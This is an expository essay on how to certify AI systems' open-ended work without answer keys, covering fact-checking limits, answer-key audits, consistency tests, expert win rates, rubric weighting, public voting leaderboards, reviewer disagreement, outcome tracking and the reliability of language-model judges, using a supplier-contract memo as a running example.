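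The search for evidence should start from the question, because a search that starts from the answer may find only pages that agree with it. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) built a grader that first looks for a match in a list of reference answers. If there is none, it uses evidence found by searching with the question alone, so it can accept correct answers missing from the list. They estimate that about 30% of the answers labeled incorrect in their dataset were factually right. Their grader's average error was 7.7%, compared with 11.2% for the best of eight older methods.

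Splitting an answer into separate claims can introduce errors. For example, "If the supplier gives 90 days' notice, it may raise prices by 5%" might be split into "The supplier gives 90 days' notice" and "The supplier may raise prices by 5%", which could both be false when the original is true. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no method in the literature with a criterion that guarantees splitting preserves truth. Arithmetic is easier to check. The survey describes a system that uses a logic program to check financial claims against filed accounts. It accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the methods it was compared with accepted between 6 and 92.

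### What claim-by-claim checking misses

Adding trivial facts to an answer can raise its factual precision without making the answer better. A memo with 20 claims, 4 of them false, has a precision of 80%. Adding 20 true statements about the parties' addresses and the contract's page count raises the precision to 90%.

It can also score perfectly while leaving out the most important fact. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, therefore add a measure of recall, the share of relevant facts that the answer covers, weighted by importance:

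$$\text{recall} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,c_k}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where $w_k$ is the importance of fact $k$ and $c_k$ is 1 if the answer covers it and 0 if not. Suppose the firm gives the liability cap a weight of 5, the right to terminate 3 and the governing law 1. A memo that leaves out only the cap covers two of the three facts, but its weighted recall is 4/9, or 44%.

Longer answers can have higher recall but lower precision. On one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about eight claims for every fact on the reference list, and GPT-4o mini made about five. Gemini's recall was slightly higher (44.4% against 42.6%), but its precision was much lower (28.6% against 38.6%). These are small, older models, but a certifier should still report both measures.

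*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) requires answers to questions about images to pass two checks. People listed the essential facts for each question, and an automatic judge checked whether the answer covered them and whether it contradicted anything known. Gemini 2.5 Pro covered the essential facts in 67.7% of its answers and avoided contradictions in 58.8%, but did both in only 46.9%. GPT-5 made fewer contradictions than Gemini but left out more essential facts.

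Relevance needs a separate check, because a memo can be accurate throughout and still be about the wrong contract. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024) first disqualifies any answer that doesn't address the request, then checks the facts in the rest.

The hardest answers to check are misleading ones made entirely of true statements. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, made such texts by taking accurate summaries of stories and changing the order of events, so that one event seemed to cause another. They tested whether automatic checkers gave the accurate summaries higher scores. A checker that verified each fact separately had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance. The best checker, which read the whole text, reached 0.64. Newer models may well do better at reading whole texts, but a method that checks each fact separately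 can't detect a change in the order of the facts.

*Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) argues that even valid reasoning from true premises can mislead, because readers draw conclusions that the text only implies. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), a study of discussions between AI models, notes that losing caveats or counterevidence can also make the remaining facts misleading. For example, a memo recommending a contract with a supplier could correctly report that the supplier has been punctual for ten years and is 8% cheaper than its rival, but omit that its only factory burned down last month.

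### Revising the answer key during the test

Somebody has to decide whether each claim is supported, and even experts can be bad at this when they work alone. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) had PhD-level specialists check claims in AI-written research reports on their own fields. The researchers already knew the status of 143 of these claims, 120 of which contained a planted error. The specialists got 60.8% of the 143 right, while someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. Their score means they missed at least 33 of the planted errors.

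The researchers' remedy is a procedure called audit-then-score. A model checks the same claims and must submit evidence wherever it disagrees with the answer key. An auditor compares that evidence with the reasons recorded in the key, and revises the key if the model's case is stronger. The model is then scored against the revised key. After three rounds with increasingly strong models and the specialists as auditors, the key was right on 90.9% of the known claims.

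In the first round, the model's verdicts led the specialists to correct 32 of their mistakes and to change 4 correct answers to wrong ones. On 19 other claims, the model was wrong and the specialists kept their correct answers. The specialists and the model were both wrong on 16 claims, and the audit corrected none of them.

Later rounds took less time because there were fewer disagreements to settle. On the test set, the original labelling took about two-thirds of the experts' time and the three audits took the rest.

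The key may drift towards the model's answers. Every revision the auditor accepts raises the model's score, whether or not the revision is right, and nobody challenges the mistakes that the model shares with the key. Suppose a model agrees with the key on 850 of 1,000 claims, and both are wrong on 30 of those. The auditor sides with the model on 90 of the 150 disagreements, wrongly in 15 cases, and correctly rejects the other 60 challenges. The model's score rises from 85% to 94%, but its true accuracy is 89.5%.

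A similar problem may affect the study's own comparison. The researchers' fact-checker, DeepFact-Eval, was the challenger in the second and third rounds. Using GPT-4.1, it then scored 83.4% on the finished benchmark, compared with 69.1% for the best rival. The lead is probably real, since no rival beat it on the known claims either, but some of it could come from DeepFact-Eval's influence on the answer key.

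Huang and colleagues acknowledge that revisions could tune the benchmark to a model's style of reasoning or search habits. They plan a new expert audit whenever revisions have changed more than 5% of the verdicts. That audit should include some claims on which the model and the key agree. A certifier comparing providers should let each of them challenge the key, score them all against the same final version, and also publish their scores under the original key.

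### Consistency tests

Some errors can be found without an answer key because two of a system's outputs can't both be right. Suppose a system puts the chance that a supplier delivers by June at 80% and the chance that it doesn't at 30%, when the two should add up to 100%. Using the system's estimates as prices, a trader could sell it one ticket for €0.80 that pays €1 if the supplier delivers by June, and another for €0.30 that pays €1 if it doesn't. The trader would collect €1.10 and pay out €1 either way.

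*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) uses imaginary bets of this kind to measure how inconsistent a set of forecasts is. One test asks for the chance of an event $P$, the chance of $Q$ if $P$ happens, and the chance of both. The forecasts should satisfy

$$P(P \text{ and } Q) = P(P) \times P(Q \mid P).$$

If a system forecasts a 10% chance that the supplier becomes insolvent, and a 90% chance that it misses its deliveries in that case, its forecast for both happening should be 9%. If that forecast is 4% instead, at least one of the three numbers is wrong, but this check can't show which.

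An inconsistency also puts a lower limit on the error. If the true chance of delivery by June is $p$ and the system gives $f_1$ for delivery and $f_2$ for no delivery, then

$$|f_1 - p| + |f_2 - (1-p)| \;\ge\; |f_1 + f_2 - 1|.$$

If a system forecasts an 80% chance that a delivery will happen and a 30% chance that it won't, the two errors add up to at least 10 points, whatever the true chance is. With forecasts of 80% and 20%, that minimum is zero, but both forecasts could still be far off, since the true chance of delivery could be 15%. A provider can also train a system to make its numbers add up without making them more accurate.

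The certifier can test advice the same way, by changing the supplier's name or the order of the clauses and seeing whether the recommendation changes. It can also raise only the liability cap, which should never turn "sign" into "don't sign". If changing only the name reverses the advice on 12 of 100 contracts, for each of the 12 either one recommendation is wrong or the decision was close enough to go either way. But a system that recommends signing every contract passes all of these tests.

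### Checking the advice on signing

A memo about a supply contract might contain the following statements.

| Statement in the memo | How to check it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's liability is capped at €200,000 | Read the contract and its amendments | Whether the cap is high enough |
| The supplier was late with 3 of its last 20 deliveries | Look up the firm's delivery records | Whether it will be late again |
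| Three months without parts would cost €600,000 | Recalculate from the firm's own figures | How likely that is |
| The chance of insolvency is 8% within one year and 5% within two | Compare the forecasts, which can't both be right | The true chance |
| The firm should sign | None | Whether this is good advice |

Before the test, the firm's lawyers list the points every memo must cover, such as the liability cap, termination rights and any recent news about the supplier. The list reflects their judgement of what matters, so the certificate should include it. The certifier then draws 200 contracts at random and has the system write a memo on each. Reviewers who haven't seen the memos look up the listed facts, and other reviewers check the memos' claims against the contracts and records.

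Suppose the memos contain 2,400 claims and 2,352 of them (98%) are correct. The 48 errors are spread over 36 memos, so only 164 memos (82%) have no incorrect claims. Of those, 150 also cover every point on the list and contain no inconsistent forecasts. The more useful figure for the firm is therefore the share of memos that pass every check, which is 75%, with a 95% interval from about 69% to 80%. Counting whole memos also avoids treating 12 claims from the same memo as independent.

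If the firm considers every one of these checks essential, at most 75% of the memos in the sample are good. That figure doesn't estimate how often the firm should follow the advice, because the provider could replace "sign" with "don't sign" in a memo's last line and the memo would still pass, unless its own figures contradicted the new conclusion.

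## Assessing open-ended answers with human judgement and later outcomes

A memo can get every contract term right and still give bad advice on whether to sign. To certify the advice, a certifier has to replace the claim that it is "correct" with one that human judgement or later outcomes can settle. The best claim to use depends on why there is no answer key. The contract figures in this section are invented.

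If many answers would be acceptable, as with a redrafted confidentiality clause, the certifier can list what a good one must contain and report how often the outputs meet those criteria. If competent people disagree about what is good, it can name a group of people and report how often they prefer the system's output to an alternative. If the answer won't be known until later, such as whether a supplier will go bankrupt within two years, it can record the system's answer, wait, and report what happened. Advice on whether to sign a contract has all three problems, so a certifier could reasonably use all three methods on the same memos and get three different verdicts.

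### Blind comparison with professional work

In *GDPval*, a benchmark from OpenAI (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts judge whether they prefer a model's work to a professional's. The team recruited professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, and drew the tasks from work they had done. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the professional's own finished product. All 1,320 tasks in the full set went through at least three human reviews.

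The published results use 220 of the tasks. Other experts from the same occupation read the request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each model attempted every task three times and three experts judged each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took over an hour on average, so testing one model took roughly 2,000 hours of expert time.

A model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which the expert preferred its work to the professional's. Reports often add ties to this figure. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the 2025 paper, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. When ties are included, parity with professionals is a little above 50%. For example, if 10% of comparisons are ties, two equally good workers each win 45%, so each wins or ties 55%.

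The margin of error on the 47.6% depends on how much the nine comparisons on each task tend to agree. If they were independent, the margin would be about 2 points. If all nine always agreed, there would in effect be only 220 results, and the margin would be nearly 7 points.

Two experts judging the same work agreed about which was better 71% of the time. When Patwardhan and colleagues showed new experts comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, 23% of the new ratings favoured GPT-5. The blinding was also imperfect. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name, so experts could sometimes guess which work came from an AI and let their views about AI affect their ratings.

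A win rate also combines qualities that a buyer may want to judge separately. Claude Opus 4.1 came first overall and did especially well on layout and formatting, while GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy. A firm that wants sound advice on contracts might prefer GPT-5, despite its lower win rate. The win rate also doesn't measure how bad a model's losses are. About 3% of the ratings of GPT-5's losses were "catastrophic", meaning that using the work would do serious harm, for example through a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. Such failures make up under 2% of all its work, but they may matter more to a buyer of legal or medical advice than the rest of it does.

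Scores have risen quickly since then. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, published with the model in April 2026, gives win-or-tie rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Later launches are harder to compare with these. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) listed results for a variant called GDPval-AA v2, which uses chess-style Elo ratings. Claude Fable 5 has 1,760 points and GPT-5.6 Sol has 1,748. On the usual Elo scale, a 12-point gap means that Fable 5 would win about 52% of contests with Sol, but the ratings don't show how often either would beat a professional. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra included no GDPval score, according to an October 2026 report by EconoTimes.

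OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) links larger gains in win rates on GDPval to faster growth in business use of its strongest models. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.34 across 19 types of department. With so few data points, the 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.7, so the link could be due to chance. Even a strong link would not show that businesses find the models more useful, because people might also use a model more if its answers were persuasive but often wrong.

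Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, think GDPval is wrong to choose fields by their share of the economy, because AI's impact is concentrated in a few, such as chip design and finance. They are promoting a rival benchmark, but a firm buying contract review would have a similar problem with GDPval. It can't learn much about supplier contracts from an average over 44 occupations, so it would have to run the same kind of comparison itself.

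### Marking against a rubric

A win rate can only be calculated by comparing outputs with those from another source. With a rubric, a written list of criteria that usually has points for each, the certifier can mark an output by itself and see where it fell short.

HealthBench tests models on 5,000 health conversations, using rubrics written by physicians. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), HealthBench's builders worked with 262 physicians across 60 countries. Leading models doubled their average scores within a year, but their worst-case performance was a third lower, and they remained unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5% on a later version, HealthBench Professional.

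A simple score, similar to weighted recall, is the number of points an output earns divided by the maximum available. Some rubrics also deduct points for harmful statements. A certifier should publish the spread of scores as well as the average, because outputs that average 60% can still include some dangerous answers.

Whoever decides how many points each criterion is worth can decide which system wins. Two providers' systems each write memos on the same 200 contracts, and reviewers mark the memos against four criteria. The firm's lawyers and its production managers have each proposed how to divide ten points among the criteria.

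| Criterion | Memos from A that meet it | Memos from B that meet it | Lawyers' points | Managers' points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains what the firm could lose under the liability cap | 90% | 60% | 5 | 2 |
| Explains what it would cost to go without the parts | 50% | 90% | 2 | 5 |
| Proposes a specific change to negotiate | 80% | 70% | 2 | 2 |
| Says what new fact would change the advice | 40% | 50% | 1 | 1 |
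| **Score for A with these points** | | | **75%** | **63%** |
| **Score for B with these points** | | | **67%** | **76%** |

System A wins by 8 points with the lawyers' weights and loses by 13 with the managers', although the marks on the memos are the same. Both groups divide seven points between the first two criteria, and A leads whenever the liability cap gets at least four of them. The certifier can report that threshold, which is more informative to a buyer than either score. If one system did better on every criterion, it would rank first with any positive weights.

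The firm should fix the weights before anyone sees the results, because afterwards a manager who prefers system B could ask for weights that make it win. For the most serious faults, the firm could use blockers instead of weights, as FrontierCode does.

Even a well-weighted rubric covers only what its writers thought of. All four criteria above are about explanation, so a memo could meet them all and still recommend the wrong decision. Adding "recommends the right decision" wouldn't help, because reviewers would again have to judge the advice without an agreed answer. A memo can also earn points for mentioning a risk in one sentence when a good lawyer would have built the whole argument around it.

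Rubrics and comparisons can give very different impressions of the same generation of models. Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from graphics to short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye applied the standards Epoch expects of human work (2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The top two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. A month later, Hong (2026) tested newer models for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and found that none of the six met the standard for an employee.

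That result is compatible with an older model's win-or-tie rate of 84.9% on GDPval because the two tests support different claims. On GDPval, a model gets the full context in the request and has to produce work that an expert likes at least as much as one professional's. At Epoch, a model has to find the context itself and then satisfy the people who would use the result. GPT-5 did worse on GDPval when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their length on average, leaving out context such as where to find the data. Epoch's result also comes from only 11 tasks at one employer, whose staff chose the tasks and know their own preferences.

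### Votes from the public

Experts are expensive, but volunteers will compare AI answers for free. The best-known site that collects their votes is Arena, the subject of *The Leaderboard Illusion*. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the site, announced the release of 100,000 votes.

Most sites of this kind turn votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each system $a$ a strength $\beta_a$, and the chance that voters prefer $a$ to $b$ depends only on the difference:

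$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_a-\beta_b)}}.$$

A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. A system therefore gets more credit for beating a strong opponent than a weak one, whereas a plain count of wins would treat both the same. The site then converts the strengths to a convenient scale. On the scale in *RSI Arena* (2026), a system rated 100 points above another should win 64% of the votes between them.

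Only the differences between ratings matter in this model, so a rating cannot show whether a system is good enough. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), people play two AI-built browser games and pick the better one. They can also answer "both bad", but that vote counts as half a win for each side, the same as a tie between two excellent games. A certifier who needs a minimum standard could enter memos by the firm's own lawyers as a competitor and see which systems rank above them.

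Describing each system by a single strength is also a simplification. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the ratings implied. The paper's explanation is that near-copies differ in only a few details, so voters decide on those. Correcting for this hardly changed the order of the leaderboard, but a firm deciding whether to pay for an upgrade to a newer version of the same model is relying on the comparison that the ratings get wrong.

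Voters also respond to presentation. *RSI Arena* found that people prefer longer and more heavily formatted answers. In *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French voting site, bold text was associated with 20.4% higher odds of winning, which would turn an even contest into about 55 to 45. The figure fell to 11.0%, or about 53 to 47, when the analysis also controlled for length and language.

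The usual remedy, called style control, adds the difference in style between the two answers, $z$, to the model:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_a-\beta_b+\gamma z)}}.$$

The coefficient $\gamma$ captures the effect of style, so the strengths estimate how people would vote if both answers had the same style. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) applied this method to length, headers, bold text and lists, and found that length mattered most. According to *RSI Arena*, style control has been the default view on Arena's leaderboard since May 2025.

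It isn't clear that the adjusted ratings are better. An answer may be longer because it covers a risk that the other one missed, and a formula that only counts words will treat some of that substance as style. *What Wins a Vote?* checked the ratings against other benchmarks and found that controlling for formatting made them agree slightly less with tests of capability and slightly more with Arena's rankings. Neither difference was statistically decisive. A more basic problem for advice on contracts is that style-controlled ratings still measure what anonymous volunteers like, and those volunteers don't have a factory that depends on the parts arriving.

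### What disagreement means

GDPval's experts agreed 71% of the time, a rate that two very different panels could produce. Suppose, for simplicity, that every comparison has two options and no ties. In the first panel, one memo is always better, but each reviewer carelessly picks the wrong one 18% of the time. Two reviewers will then agree on about 0.82² + 0.18² = 71% of comparisons. In the second panel, nobody is careless. All the reviewers agree on 42% of comparisons and split evenly on the other 58%, for reasons they could defend. Two reviewers will agree on half of that 58% by chance, so the agreement rate is again 42% + 29% = 71%.

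Adding reviewers will fix the first panel. A majority of three careless reviewers picks the better memo about 92% of the time, and a larger panel does better. In the second panel, a majority vote on the 58% only reflects which kind of reviewer happened to be more common that day.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) calls a rating task indeterminate when an item can have more than one correct rating, because the item or the criteria are ambiguous or because people disagree on principle. Test builders commonly combine an item's different ratings into one "gold label", then choose the automatic grader that best matches these labels. The grader chosen this way performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allows for several correct ratings.

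When reviewers disagree about a memo, a certifier can check whether they were careless or hold different but defensible views. The easiest check is to give them some of the same memos again a few weeks later, without telling them. Careless reviewers will contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other, while reviewers with a settled view will mostly repeat it. The certifier can also include memos with a planted error, such as a liability cap ten times too high, because a reviewer who misses several of those isn't reading closely. Then it can show each side the other's reasons. If a lawyer says "I hadn't seen the amendment" and changes the verdict, the disagreement was an oversight. If both reviewers understand each other and neither changes their verdict, both readings may be defensible.

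Some of the remaining disagreement comes from the wording of the question. A lawyer asked "Does this memo protect the firm?" may think of lawsuits, while a production manager may think of an idle factory. Splitting the question in two would remove that ambiguity, but reviewers could still disagree about which danger is worse. Training shouldn't remove that disagreement, because it reflects a real choice the firm has to make.

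Majority voting can hide disagreement between groups of reviewers. If a panel has three lawyers and two production managers, and the lawyers always agree with one another, the majority verdict is the lawyers' verdict. Suppose the lawyers approve 160 of 200 memos and the managers approve 90. The certificate would show that the panel approved 80%, and readers would not know that the managers, who bear the consequences, approved 45%. The certifier can publish both figures without any extra reviewing. The certifier can also ask reviewers to mark every verdict they would consider reasonable, not only their favourite, to distinguish a preference for another memo from a judgement that this one is bad.

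### Waiting for the outcome

Outcomes seem to resolve these arguments, since the supplier either delivers or doesn't. They also test the accuracy of forecasts, which expert opinion may not. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) notes that subject-matter experts are often poor forecasters in their own fields, so the memo that lawyers prefer may contain the least accurate estimate of whether the supplier will fail.

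Researchers have the most experience with this method in forecasting tests. *ForecastBench* (2024) has models estimate the probability of events that have not yet been decided, so no training data can contain the outcomes. In its first results, language models did worse than superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of prediction), but that comparison is now two years old.

Comparisons between AI and human forecasters need to identify the humans and give their number, just as they would for an expert panel. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that "superforecaster level" in recent studies usually means the combined forecast of a group. In one study, members of the public and experts each answered 20 questions randomly assigned from a set of 200. In a contest run by the forecasting site Metaculus, groups of about ten experts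 competed against a combination of the best AI systems on around 100 questions.

These are small numbers for a method in which luck matters so much. *AIA Forecaster* points out that the Metaculus series had only 48 questions for comparing models with people. If 48 events each have a 50% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 60% every time has a 24% chance of getting a better Brier score than one who correctly says 50%, because at least 27 of the events may happen. A test with the usual 5% risk of error would need about 600 such questions to have an 80% chance of showing that the forecaster who says 50% is better. The firm would need even more contracts, because one recession can ruin many suppliers at once and their outcomes are then not independent.

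Selection is a harder problem than luck because more data doesn't fix it. Forecasting tests need questions that resolve soon and without dispute, and *AIA Forecaster* criticizes the questions this leads to, such as those about chess ratings and podcast rankings. The firm has a similar problem because it sees outcomes only for the contracts it signs. Suppose the system reviews 200 new contracts, recommends signing 120 and declining 80, and the firm follows its advice. Two years later, 108 of the signed contracts have gone well. The 80 declined contracts have no outcome, so anywhere from none to all of them could have been good. The share of recommendations that were right is therefore between 108 and 188 out of 200, or between 54% and 94%.

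The firm can narrow that range by signing a few of the declined contracts anyway, chosen at random from those small enough to risk. If it signs 20 and 14 go badly, it can estimate that about 56 of the 80 refusals were right, which would bring the total to 82%. Few managers will want to sign contracts they were advised against, and if they pick the ones that look safest, the estimate will be unreliable.

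Waiting for outcomes can also make an evaluation out of date. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 between April and early September 2026, so a firm that waits two years to learn how its contracts turned out will probably be evaluating a system it no longer uses. Earlier outcomes, such as whether the first delivery arrives on time, are available while the result is still useful, but they measure less of what the firm wanted to know.

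Nobody knows how long it will take before an answer to an unsolved question can be verified. *UQ* (2025) tests models on such questions. Since there is no answer key, a language model screens each answer. It is instructed to work out at least a partial solution of its own, then reject any answer that is incomplete or contains an error. An answer that passes is worth an expert's time but may still be wrong, because the screening model has no known solution to check it against. In mathematics, a proof checker can sometimes verify an answer the same day. In other fields, people have to examine the answer, and they may never agree. Some questions are unsolved because they are very hard, others because they are badly posed or have interested nobody, so a system's success rate on them isn't an estimate of how well it will do on a firm's everyday questions.

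### What the certifier can still certify

These methods all produce numbers, which a certifier can report as rigorously as a score on renewal dates, provided they state on the certificate whose judgement, which criteria or which outcomes the numbers describe. For the advice on signing, the certificate might contain the following.

| Kind of claim | Wording | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | On 200 random contracts, one of three named lawyers compared the system's memo blind with a staff lawyer's, and rated it as good or better on 116 (58%) | Whether other lawyers, or the production managers, would agree |
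| Criteria | The memos earned 75% of the points with the lawyers' weights and 63% with the managers' | Whether the recommendations were right |
| Outcome | Of 120 contracts signed on the system's advice, 108 had no dispute or serious loss within two years | How the 80 declined contracts would have gone, and how a newer version would do |

The 58% has a 95% interval from about 51% to 65%, but that interval accounts only for chance in which contracts the certifier drew, not in which lawyers it chose. The sample contains only three lawyers, and the firm would learn nothing about a fourth by having those three read another 1,000 memos. To support a claim about lawyers in general, the certifier would need to recruit many of them, ideally at random, and give each a few memos.

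A provider could fairly reply that society already relies on judgement for more serious matters. Examiners assess trainee surgeons by watching them, and journals decide what to publish by asking two or three reviewers, who often disagree. Neither has an answer key to check against. If such judgements are good enough for medicine and science, it seems unreasonable to demand more of software that comments on supply contracts.

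The reply is right that a certificate based on judgement can be worth having. A firm that knows its own lawyers prefer the system's memos to a colleague's has learned something useful, even though the lawyers might be wrong. But licensing rarely rests on judgement alone. Candidates usually also sit exams with known answers and work under supervision, and once licensed they can lose their licence or be sued when things go wrong. A provider can also replace a model overnight, whereas a licensed lawyer remains the same person, and a model's bad habit can affect every firm that uses it, not only one lawyer's clients. When a journal accepts a paper after peer review, a few reviewers and an editor have judged it worth publishing, but other scientists still try to repeat the experiment.

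## Using model judges without an answer key

Testing one model on GDPval took roughly 2,000 hours of expert time. A model judge, a language model used as a grader, can mark as many answers at a tiny fraction of the cost, so many tests of open-ended work now use one.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes the two main forms of model judging. The judge either scores one answer or picks the better of two answers to the same question. Choosing between two answers can reveal smaller differences, but comparing every pair of 20 systems takes 190 match-ups. Scoring needs only one pass per system, although the scores may shift if the certifier changes the judge.

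Scores given without a reference answer are also unstable. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 judges rate each answer ten times. Even the steadiest judges gave their most common score only 70% to 80% of the time. Most scores were near the top of the scale, which produced many ties. On a five-point scale, one judge based on Llama 70B scored the preferred answer higher in 50% of pairs and gave both answers the same score in another 42%.

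A certifier can reduce both problems by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. If the judge assigns a 60% probability to an 8 and 40% to a 9, the rating is 8.4 every time. Such methods improved average accuracy by up to 5 percentage points, but a more precise score can still be wrong.

### Hiding the answer key

Researchers can measure how well a model judges without an answer key by giving it questions with known answers and withholding those answers. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) did this in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, using 755 questions about perovskite solar cells. Some questions ask for a number from one paper, others for a count, a median or a trend across many papers. A program calculated the right answers from a database of 45,441 device records.

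Six systems answered every question, giving 4,530 answers. They all used the same small model, Qwen3-14B, but differed in what they could look up and how. One had no sources, four searched the literature in various ways, and one also ran queries on the device database. Overall, 20.4% of the answers were correct.

Three judges then marked each answer correct or incorrect under three conditions. They saw the answer key with its tolerance for rounding, the passages and query results the system had retrieved, or only the question and answer.

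| Judge | What it saw besides the question and answer | Agreement with the truth | Kappa | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Accuracy it reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Key | 99.4% | 0.982 | 0.1% | 2.3% | 20.1% |
| | Retrieved material | 86.1% | 0.576 | 8.9% | 33.2% | 20.8% |
| | Nothing | 84.9% | 0.557 | 11.1% | 30.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Key | 88.4% | 0.673 | 10.3% | 16.6% | 25.2% |
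| | Retrieved material | 67.7% | 0.226 | 30.1% | 40.9% | 36.0% |
| | Nothing | 55.2% | 0.087 | 45.7% | 41.1% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Key | 85.0% | 0.621 | 17.0% | 7.3% | 32.5% |
| | Retrieved material | 70.5% | 0.248 | 25.6% | 44.5% | 31.7% |
| | Nothing | 49.2% | 0.112 | 58.0% | 22.4% | 62.1% |

Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

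where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the judge accepted the same number of answers at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. The correction matters here because 79.6% of the answers were wrong, so a judge that rejected everything would agree with the truth 79.6% of the time. Its kappa would be 0.

With the retrieved material, Claude accepted 20.8% of the answers. Chance agreement is therefore 0.208 × 0.204 + 0.792 × 0.796 = 67.3%, and kappa is (0.861 − 0.673) / (1 − 0.673), or about 0.58. This is only slightly higher than the 0.557 Claude achieved with nothing to consult, and well below its nearly perfect result with the answer key.

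This failure doesn't show in the accuracy Claude reported. Out of 1,000 answers, about 204 are correct and 796 are wrong. With the retrieved material, Claude rejects 33.2% of the correct ones (68) and accepts 8.9% of the wrong ones (71). These mistakes almost cancel, so the reported accuracy of 20.8% is close to the true 20.4%, even though 139 verdicts are wrong. About a third of the answers Claude accepts are wrong.

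The errors cancel only because the true accuracy is near 20%. With the same error rates, the judge would mark 44% of the answers as correct in a set where 60% were correct.

Claude's error rate as a judge also varied with the system it was judging. With nothing to consult, it accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers from the system that queried the database, but only 6% to 11% of those from text-based systems. It estimated the database system's accuracy at 66.4%, when the actual figure was 52.6%. Seeing the queries helped Claude catch some faults, such as a mean where the question asked for a median, but it still accepted 26.0% of that system's wrong answers.

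When they couldn't see the retrieved material, both Qwen judges ranked the system without sources first, although it was right only 4.2% of the time. Claude did better, ordering 13 of the 15 pairs of systems correctly without the material and 14 with it.

### From solar cells to advice

The judges in this study mostly lacked information. Nobody can check a median across hundreds of papers by reading eight passages, and a judge with access to the database could have calculated the answer itself. The results are therefore weaker evidence about tasks where the judge can see everything it needs, such as checking renewal dates against the whole contract.

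A judge can still accept wrong answers when it has the right document. On questions about a single paper, Claude accepted 30.0% of the wrong answers even with the retrieved passages. A paper may report results for several devices, and a judge can't always tell whether a system has picked the right one. A contract with three amendments could cause the same problem.

For advice and other prose, researchers usually have no answer key and can only check whether the judge agrees with people. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, had five models explain in one sentence what speakers meant in excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored all 3,560 explanations, and trained people rated 60 of them. The judge's scores reflected the broad differences people found between models, but they were often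 higher or lower than people's scores and were unreliable for nuanced or non-literal remarks. The researchers recommend using such judges to screen out weak models, but not to replace people. People rated only 12 explanations per model, so even the broad match is uncertain.

*EuroExec* (2026), which tests models on business decisions, is closer to the contract case. It also favors human experts as judges, after the one leading model it tried in that role showed biases that earlier research had found. A model judging advice on whether to sign the contract may not know how long the factory can run without parts, and even a well-written memo may not include that information.

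### A test of 21 judges

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 models from nine providers. In each judgement, the model chose between two answers from one of three benchmarks. MT-Bench records which answer experts preferred, JudgeBench records which is objectively correct, and RewardBench records which is labelled as better in its data.

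On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with the experts 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues conclude that raw agreement overstates every judge's ability by 34 to 41 points, but the overstatement is probably smaller. They put chance agreement at about one-third, in which case 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. The most likely reason for the lower kappas is that they include comparisons the experts called ties, which raw agreement leaves out. On RewardBench, which has no ties, the average gap between raw agreement and kappa was about 10 points. A certifier who reports either measure should say how it treats ties.

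A judge that does well on one benchmark may do badly on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, which suggests that a judge can predict experts' preferences fairly well and still be bad at recognizing correct answers. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 ranked in the top four on all three benchmarks.

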